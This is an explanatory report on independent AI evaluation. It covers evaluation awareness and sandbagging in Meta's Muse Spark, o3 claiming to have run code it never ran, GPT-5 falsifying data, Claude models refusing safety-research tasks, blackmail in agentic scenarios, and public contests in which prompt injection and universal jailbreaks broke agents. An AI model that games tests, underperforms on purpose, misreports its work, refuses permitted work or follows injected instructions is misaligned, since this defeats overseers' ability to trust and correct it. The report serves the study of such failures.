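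The most fully documented public case is Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Apollo Research tested it for Meta and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model often described Apollo's scenarios as alignment tests, named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should act well because it was in a safety evaluation.

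Meta then looked for the same thing in its own tests of the model's behaviour. It had an AI classifier read Muse Spark's reasoning and mark every sample in which the model suspected a test. The summary of Meta's report puts the rate at 19.8% on publicly available benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones. A later chapter gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which are close to the simple averages of the rates it lists for each test:

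| Test | Who can see it | Samples in which the model suspected a test |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Public | 35.8% |
| DeceptionBench, longer conversations | Public | 35.6% |
| ImpossibleBench | Public | 12.0% |
| AbstentionBench | Public | 8.5% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Public | 7.0% |
| IHEval | Public | 6.8% |
| Underspecified Intent | Meta only | 2.2% |
| Underlying User Intent | Meta only | 0.4% |
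| Sycophancy | Meta only | 0.2% |

Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included discussions of the public tests, or that Meta's own scenarios looked more realistic. The subject matter may also play a part, because DeceptionBench pressures a model to lie, which looks like a test to almost anyone, while Meta's internal tests deal with vague requests and flattery. Without the two DeceptionBench rows, the public average falls to about 8.6%. That is still well above the internal rate, but part of the headline gap between public and private tests comes from DeceptionBench.

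Awareness of being tested distorts a score only if it changes what the model does. Meta found that Muse Spark did better on three tests in the samples where it voiced suspicion than in those where it did not, and the differences were statistically significant. On AbstentionBench, which rewards a model for declining to answer when it lacks the information, it behaved correctly in 82% of the samples where it voiced suspicion and 57% of the others. But it voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of samples, so even if awareness caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by only about two points. Meta warns that something else could explain both the suspicion and the better behaviour, and that a model can notice a test without writing that down, so the rates of voiced suspicion are a minimum for awareness.

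Meta found that the model showed suspicion of being tested in no more than 2.1% of samples from its tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Those tests had affected the decision to release the model, and Meta concluded that the decision stood. Apollo could not show whether awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour in Apollo's tests.

Apollo's and Meta's results differed more sharply on sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Both told the model that its results would affect whether it was deployed. Meta found that accuracy dropped by about two to four percentage points, which was significant on only two of six question sets. Apollo reported a 32% rate of underperformance in tests that spelled out how a result would lead to deployment or not. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the teams asked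 nearly the same question about the same model in the same period, and Apollo, the outside evaluator, got a much more worrying result. Meta attributes the difference to Apollo's more explicit description of the stakes.

Meta says it studied its own behaviour tests after Apollo's result. Meta may already have known about the problem, but this is the clearest case of an outsider's finding leading a developer to check its own tests.

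Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) repeated the check on the next version in July. The average rate of suspicion rose from 10.9% to 27.9%, mostly because Meta had changed the tests. On DeceptionBench, which both reports cover, the rate fell from about 36% to 29%. Agentic Misalignment contributed most to the new average. In this test, the model handles a fictional company's email and can keep its job or its goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark 1.1 suspected a test in 75% of those samples. It acted harmfully in 0.3% of them, compared with 4.1% of the samples in which it voiced no suspicion. The benchmark's headline figure of 1.1% is about a quarter of the rate in the samples without voiced suspicion. Both rates are low, and the same confounders may apply.

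Experiments that add or remove a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause and effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, reported that removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. Awareness had appeared in 1% to 2% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in 20.6% with experimental models that were still in training. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during a test and reasoned about what the grader would reward. A public benchmark cannot show any of this, however many companies run it, because a model that adjusts its behaviour to the test will score well each time.

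### A model that invented its own actions

In April 2025, Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shortly before its release. OpenAI reported record scores for o3 on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, which check whether a final answer is right. Transluce's researchers examined what the model said about its own work, both in their own conversations with it and in many more held by an AI agent. The version they tested could not run code, but it often claimed to have done so and invented further details to defend the claim when a user challenged it. In one conversation, it gave a number it said was prime, claimed to have checked, and blamed a copying mistake when the user pointed out that the number was not prime.

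OpenAI knew that o3 sometimes made things up. Its documentation reported that the model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, roughly double the rate of its predecessor, o1. But that test covers facts about the outside world, so it could not reveal that o3 also made things up about what it had just done. A coding benchmark that gives the model working tools could not reveal this either. Transluce searched for the behaviour deliberately, so its transcripts prove that it occurs but give little indication of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

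Apollo Research found related behaviour in later models by placing them in staged scenarios with a goal to pursue. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it was deceptive less often than o3. Apollo also wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, sometimes falsifies data and pretends to have finished a task. Because Transluce and Apollo used quite different methods, their overlapping findings are less likely to come from a quirk of one team's set-up.

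### Two developers test each other's models

An exercise in the summer of 2025 prompted Anthropic's remark about no single research team. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Each acted as an outside evaluator, though also a competitor. Both relaxed some of their models' usual external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

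Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. It judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with questions designed to provoke false answers and found that they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Its own o3 and o4-mini declined much less often and got more answers wrong. Which models look better here depends on whether a benchmark counts right answers, which favours guessing, or wrong answers, which favours declining. Each company had been measuring its models with its own preferred balance between the two.

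Some of the findings were not new to OpenAI. Anthropic also reported excessive flattery of users in most of the models it examined, including its own, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for that reason four months earlier. The exercise shows that a second team can learn something without embedded access, since the testers mostly used the same interfaces as paying customers. But the two developers have similar staff, tools and worries, and a team with a different background may find more.

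### Attacks, tools and people

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gathers results from two years of tests on more than 30 systems, the newest from October 2025, and a few of these results concern what benchmarks leave out. The institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. Finding it took an expert ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

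The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks in a public contest. The benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes resistance mostly to how much work the developer has put into defences. A buyer who chose a model by its GPQA score would therefore learn little about how easily someone could misuse it.

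Only the seven-hour case is a clear example of an outsider finding something that nobody had published, because the tester had to invent a new attack. In the ten-minute case, the tester used an attack that was already public, so the company could have found the vulnerability itself.

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do if it runs in a weak scaffold, the software that lets it use tools or divide up a job. In late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%, compared with the same generation of models in a minimal set-up. The institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its own hacking tasks, which raised the success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The new version matched the old one's results with about 13% of the text budget. An evaluator in a hurry would have missed this, but a developer's own staff could have found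 it with the same two weeks of work.

The institute's human uplift studies are harder to replicate with a fixed set of questions. In one study, people without scientific training wrote a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Measuring how much of a model's biology knowledge a novice can use requires an experiment like this, because scores on biology questions measure only what the model knows.

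Outside tests can also make a model look less dangerous. In the institute's cyber range, a simulated network where a model must carry out a long series of steps, models increasingly completed the first of three stages but usually failed the next two. A set of separate hacking puzzles would have made them look more dangerous. All these models are old by late 2026, and the capability results in particular will have changed.

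### Faults in the benchmarks themselves

Academics have also checked the benchmarks themselves. Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each test measured what it was meant to measure. About half did not clearly define what they were testing, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so for the rest, readers cannot tell whether a lead of a point or two is more than luck. These faults affect every developer that reports the scores, which makes them shared blind spots. The review covers benchmark design and reporting, and does not identify weaknesses in particular models.

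Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how Stanford researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong searched benchmarks for faulty questions. They used statistical methods from measurement theory to find questions that unusually many models got wrong. An AI model then wrote a justification for flagging each one, and people made the final check. The researchers estimate that as many as one in twenty benchmark questions could have serious flaws. In one benchmark the correct answer was "$5", and the grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. After one benchmark was corrected, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest among the models compared to second place.

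Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions that the method flagged were flawed, but this figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions it missed. Because the method relies on many models failing the same question, it should be good at catching wrong answer keys and poor at catching questions that models get right because they saw them in training. It also cannot detect subjects that a benchmark leaves out. Still, comparing companies' results question by question can expose a shared fault that their total scores hide.

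The developers had the same questions and scores to work with. Koyejo told Stanford HAI that reactions among benchmark organisations had been mixed, with most agreeing that they need more reliable tests but many reluctant to commit to maintaining them.

### When outsiders agreed with the company

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe resulting from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some nonpublic material from Anthropic. It agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

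Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and unsuitably framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it. METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

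METR eventually agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so since its release. This is stronger support than a second reading of the same survey would have been. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the evaluations, because a company that had automated a field might not say so. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, and it published a second review to cover the changes.

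Evaluators also publish reassuring results. Apollo Research lists 16 assessments of new models between August 2024 and July 2026, and in at least five it found no greater risk of scheming than in earlier models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether four models, acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. The test found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in safety-related work. A test that recorded only sabotage would have missed these refusals, which can also hold up research.

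### Method, access or time

These institutions publish null results more often than most, because the developer or the government has asked them for a verdict whatever they find. Other evaluators have little reason to write up a month of testing that found nothing, and developers have little reason to announce faults they caught before release. Both omissions make outside evaluators look better than they are. Limits on publication can have the opposite effect by hiding what outsiders find. UK AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tests, and contracts can limit what an evaluator may publish.

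No one held other conditions, such as access, time and expertise, constant either. METR's code reviews needed a new method and paid experts, but no special access. Its finding that GPT-5 cheated needed access to the model's reasoning. UK AISI's better scaffold required two weeks of work but no particular independence. Apollo's disagreement with Meta over sandbagging comes closest to a fair comparison, because both teams tested the same model and could read its reasoning. But Apollo specialises in this kind of test, and there is no public record of how many hours each team spent.

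A proper trial would give an internal team and an outside team the same version of a model, the same access and the same number of days, and have a third party match their findings. It would also need a second internal team to show whether an outsider adds more than another insider would. The experimenters could plant some faults beforehand, as the railway researchers did, to learn what both sides missed. In every case described above, the outsider had a different question, more access than the public or more time than a benchmark run takes, and usually two of the three.

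## What do bounties and public red-teaming contests add?

METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI assign small teams of specialists to a model, often with access the public lacks. In bounties and public contests, hundreds or thousands of people attack the same models, most with no inside access, and the organisers pay those who succeed.

### How a bounty works

A bounty starts with a scope, the list of flaws the company will pay for. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March. Its scope includes attacks that take over another person's AI agent and make it leak information or do harm, but only if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, so getting a chatbot to use rude language earns nothing. OpenAI's own staff sort the reports.

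OpenAI runs narrower, private bounties for the jailbreaks that worry it most. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), it asked researchers to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set the same task for GPT-5, with $25,000 for the first success and $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions using several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and the same top prize. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and raised the prize to $50,000. Entrants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may hear little about what they find.

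Anthropic has also kept its bounties invite-only, explaining in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that this lets it respond to submissions promptly.

### From chatbots to agents

A contest has a closing date, a leaderboard and the same tasks for everyone. The first large contest for AI models took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models in two and a half days. They could choose among 21 topics, from cybersecurity to human rights.

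Entrants sent 2,702 attempts to the judges. ITPro Today reports that the judges accepted 76% of the attempts to get faulty maths out of a chatbot, 61% of those for geographic misinformation and 45% of those for legal misinformation. Developers already knew that chatbots got facts wrong, so they probably learned little from these figures. The public could not use them to choose between products either. Entrants did not know whose model they were talking to, and Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* that the agreements with the companies were more restrictive than he would have liked.

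By 2025 the targets were AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan and UK AISI ran from 8 March to 6 April that year, sponsored by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agents ran on 22 models, some unreleased, from eight companies. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of what counted as breaking them. In one, the agent shops for a customer it knows is 14, so it must not buy a gun. New scenarios appeared every week. An AI judge assessed each submission quickly, and entrants could appeal to human experts at the British and American institutes. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first.

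Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers' paper gives a headline success rate of 12.7%, but that is a share of sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model, for every kind of behaviour that the contest targeted. Attacks that reached the agent through outside material, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed to it directly. Earlier tests had mostly used simple chatbot conversations, so they would have missed much of the problem.

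The attacks also worked across companies. The organisers picked 4,700 of the best and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too. This is good evidence of a weakness common to the industry, which each company's own testing had failed to remove. The companies already knew about the weakness and paid for the contest because they were worried about it. Gray Swan has its own defences, so alarming results also suit its business, although it told entrants in *Agent Red Teaming* that it would not train those defences on their attacks.

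The organisers turned the 4,700 attacks into a benchmark. They planned to keep the leaderboard private and update it from later contests, because developers could otherwise tune their models to resist a list of known attacks. Contests have since become routine. Microsoft researchers and others ran *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to attack an AI email assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models on Gray Swan's platform, and that 8,648 of their 67,634 submissions succeeded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a recurring Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a three-week public bounty on commercial agent software that Reflection is sponsoring with other developers.

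### A fixed test and a crowd

Anthropic has tested the same kind of safeguard both ways. The safeguard consists of classifiers, AI filters that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

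Anthropic then improved the classifiers and tested them on a fixed set of 10,000 attack prompts that it had generated automatically. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their attacks to be universal and paid the four a total of $55,000.

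The contest showed that a determined person could find a universal jailbreak in less than a week, which the fixed test could not have shown. It did not prove the fixed test wrong, since four complete successes in more than 300,000 chats is a very low rate, and Anthropic had said beforehand that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), like other work that year, found that defences which score well on fixed tests generally do much worse against people who adapt to them.

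The two crowds put in similar hours, about 3,000 and 3,700, but the second had 339 people, nearly twice as many as the first. This doesn't show that more people matter more than more hours, because too much else changed. The second crowd had eight questions instead of ten, and probably faced a less strict version of the classifiers. An automatic grader also told entrants immediately whether an answer counted, which Anthropic says made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker.

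The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the first round for counting only universal jailbreaks, arguing that an attack that worked on some of the ten questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. The second round gives his argument some support. All 339 people got past the first question, but counting only universal jailbreaks would show just one success.

### Why more people find more

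Public contests attract people whom a testing team would be unlikely to hire. At DEF CON in 2023, two participants found problems without needing any hacking skill. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student whose first language is German, asked the models the same questions in English and German and found that the models more often stated falsehoods with confidence in German. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked about a founding figure of Oklahoma and got a flattering account that left out the man's part in passing racist laws.

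A 2024 contest shows the same thing with fewer restrictions on what entrants could look for. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty at DEF CON on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Entrants could report any systematic way the model fell short of its documentation. One, a security engineer, concentrated on getting past the model's safety filter. Another, with a background in policy research, noticed that the documentation seemed to approve of using the model for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The institute changed the documentation.

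Prize rules can encourage entrants to try different approaches. If only the first person to find something gets paid, entrants have little reason to try what everyone else will try. Anthropic has offered rewards for jailbreaks that are both "novel" and universal. Singapore's government agency IMDA awarded points according to how often entrants solved each task, as it explains in *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026). Such rules should make entrants' misses less alike, and so lower the covariance in the formula.

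Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounties for ordinary software on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for companies. The number of flaws found rose slightly faster than the number of hunters, h, in proportion to h^1.10, so a bounty with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. But this compares different companies' bounties, and a company with a large website probably has both more hunters and more flaws. Doubling the number of hunters for one product would probably increase finds by less than this, because the newcomers would repeat some of what others had found.

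On the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted to their data, a hunter's tenth find in the same bounty was about 70 times rarer than a first find, but across all the bounties together it was only about 11 times rarer. So hunters who had stopped finding flaws in one product could still find them in others. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each person's particular skills and way of thinking, which reveal some flaws in a product and then few more. They advise companies to spend more on recruiting new participants and less on keeping successful ones.

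Money explains part of the pattern too. Rewards for later finds were higher, but not by enough to make up for the added difficulty, and hunters left for new bounties where easy flaws remained. Each new bounty reduced reports to existing ones. The rate of finds also fell with time, to about 40% of its earlier level when a bounty was ten times as old.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their earlier entrants when they move a private bounty to a new model. Maillart's results suggest that starting with new people would work better, although both companies also accept new applicants, and a new model may give experienced hunters new flaws to find. Companies that select their entrants also lose some of the variety that makes a crowd useful.

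### What crowds tend to miss

Public bounties and contests are poorly suited to finding rare failures. Under OpenAI's public bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent one time in ten earns nothing, though a criminal who tried it on a thousand targets would hijack about a hundred. Even a contest with many attempts can miss rare failures. If the 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 agent contest had been like ordinary conversations, there would have been an 83% chance that at least one contained a once-in-a-million failure. But the judges were checking for violations defined by the scenarios, so they could easily have missed it.

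Failures that develop slowly are even harder to catch. A chatbot that gradually makes a lonely person more dependent on it would look harmless in the fifty minutes that entrants had at DEF CON in 2023.

Crowds also don't look for tendencies that no prize covers. Someone competing to make an agent leak data might ignore the agent's claims about actions it never took, like those Transluce found in o3. Broadening the rules helps less than one might hope. Entrants in the OLMo bounty could challenge almost any claim in the documentation, but the vast majority of reports concerned the safety filter, because the entrants were hackers, who like to break filters.

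Languages and cultures with few entrants also get little attention. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes current red-teaming as mostly Western-focused. Singapore's government held a challenge that year to fill the gap, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that it covered bias in nine countries and their languages. In 2026 Singapore's IMDA gave separate prizes to the best entrants from each country in the regional-language part of its contest. Organisers have to recruit for this deliberately, since open entry may not be enough. When the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government agency ran an online exercise open to any adult living in the US, 457 people enrolled.

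### Duplicates, weak reports and arguments

Someone has to review every report that a crowd submits. In the OLMo bounty, 495 people produced 200 reports in two days, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review. The judges returned most reports at the first check, usually because the entrant had shown one example of a known kind of failure, which does not establish that the model fails systematically. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could check entrants' arguments against the data, which contradicted them in several cases.

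The judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples, alongside the $500 reward for systematic flaws. Entrants mass-produced jailbreaks to collect the smaller reward, and the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. But the $50 payments also kept the security engineer going through frustrating early rejections. The engineer learned to demonstrate systematic flaws and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 the organisers paid out.

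The judges also discovered that the organisers had connected the safety filter in a more permissive way than intended, which made jailbreaks easier. Many reports therefore reflected how the organisers had combined the model and the filter, and someone who tested the two separately would not have found the same flaws.

Large totals from contests need care for similar reasons. The 2026 study of 13 models treated an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched another attack on the same model and scenario. An attack with one word changed counted as new, and the same attack on two models counted twice. The 8,648 successes therefore measure how often people got through, and the number of separate weaknesses must be much smaller.

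Judges may also disagree about what counts as a failure. At DEF CON in 2023, one task was to make a model say that some groups of people are worth less than others. An entrant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing how useful the job is, but Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser and judge, thought it did rank people. McGregor and colleagues warn that a company that invites reports on law, medicine or other cultures needs judges who know those subjects. They suspect that they coped with 200 reports partly because the hackers' backgrounds were so similar. A more varied group would find more kinds of flaws, but its reports would take more work to judge.

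### Legal risk and where to report

People who test models outside an official bounty may be breaking the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The paper also reported that researchers chose safer topics, or kept findings among friends, because they did not know how companies would react. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone the risk deterred altogether.

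They proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which usually means reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for up to 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, so that the company would not choose who evaluates its models.

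One objection to giving researchers legal protection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who caused harm or broke the disclosure rules would lose it. Who decides what counts as good faith therefore matters a great deal. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour.

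Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers. They also promise to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if a third party takes action against them. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot may still face action from the company that made the underlying model.

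Legal protection for good-faith AI research remains incomplete in the United States. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. CyberScoop also found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tight control over their own programmes. Anthropic tells researchers in its policy not to disclose a flaw without notice from the company, though it says it only wants to agree on the timing.

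Even someone with no legal worries may not know where to send a report. Longpre wrote in 2025 that people who find a flaw usually keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media. He proposed a single form whose contents would go to every organisation the flaw affects. This matters because, in the agent contest, attacks on one company's model often worked on its competitors' models too.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they asked for different information and did not pass reports to one another. Telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more. In July 2026 the three released FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a new reporting system, with six required questions and up to 30 in all. Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but so far only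 a few organisations have agreed to receive its reports directly. Private bounties may also limit its use, because someone who finds a jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement with one company may not be free to warn the others.

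## What are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

Entrants in a public contest usually see only a model's responses. Evaluators invited by a company may see much more, such as a version without safety filters, the model's full reasoning or records of its training. In exchange, they accept limits on what they can publish. The companies set most of these terms. In the safety policies that GovAI quotes, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

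### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with black-box access can question a model and read its answers but cannot see its internal workings. Anyone with an account can do this once a model is on sale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing the public version is not enough. Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, since a model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it. Rate limits, which cap how many questions a user may send, can leave an evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics. Any harm may also have reached the public before evaluators test the released version.

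Evaluators need a copy of a model without its safeguards to see what those safeguards hide. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received both the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets programmers run a model from their own software. Asking both versions the same questions can show how much the safeguards hold back.

METR also received the model's raw reasoning. The year before, it had used such reasoning to check whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. Charnock and colleagues point out that the reasoning also helps an evaluator tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to.

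Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator with black-box access has to estimate how often a model would give a particular dangerous reply by asking repeatedly and counting, but one with log-probabilities can calculate it. If the reply is five tokens long and each has a probability of 0.16 given those before it, the whole reply has a probability of 0.16⁵, or about one in 10,000. An evaluator would have to sample about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The calculation covers only one exact wording, so it gives a minimum for how often the model would say something to the same effect.

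White-box access is full access to the model, which lets an evaluator read its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and fine-tune it (train it further). Charnock and colleagues cite research in which red-teamers who could use the model's internal state got more robust results than they could from questions alone. Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that a model had seemed to lack. If a little extra training brings out such an ability, anyone who stole the model could bring it out too.

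None of this shows an evaluator how the developer trained the model. OpenAI had to prompt three models to find out that they had been trained on SWE-bench tasks, whereas someone with the training data could have searched it for the tasks. A developer's internal test results also help an outsider see which areas the developer hasn't tested.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

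| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues wrote the levels to fill a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, similarly asks for "sufficient technical access". The code accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and they believe these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a company could satisfy the code for now with black-box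 access and very little information.

Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale in January 2026, based on how far an auditor has to trust the company. They called the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one particular system. At AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them about anything important. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

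The two scales measure different things, so an evaluator could have full white-box access to a model and still have to take the company's word that customers receive the same model. The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 look closer to AAL-2 than earlier work did, because the evaluators can read internal records and interview staff. Some of the people arguing for deeper access would also benefit from it. Charnock led both GovAI's paper and the one on access levels, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do outside evaluations.

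### Days, weeks and months

Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators typically had only days with a model. Evaluators inside the companies have since had more time, according to GovAI, METR's *Updates*, Mowshowitz, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| When | Who tested | Time | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
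| 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release |
| March 2026 | One METR employee at Anthropic | Three weeks | Part of its system for monitoring internal AI agents |
| July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Six days on site | How OpenAI's agents behaved in one incident |
| August to October 2026 | METR at Anthropic, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | Eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
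| Published October 2026 | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks | OpenAI's monitoring system |
| Announced November 2026 | Six Apollo Research employees at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models might secretly work against their developer |

Some of these visits uncovered previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' internal safeguards, which testing through a public interface could not have reached.

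With more time, evaluators are more likely to see rare failures. An evaluator who can run 1,000 conversations a day needs a month to run the 30,000 that give a good chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure. In five days, the chance is only 39%. Evaluators also need time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and repeat surprising results. Charnock and colleagues note that the extra time reduces false alarms as well as missed failures. A longer test also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may interfere with the release schedule.

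Working on site does not guarantee good access. During their six days at OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved in the incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In those respects they had less to work with than METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API.

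### Testing before a model is finished

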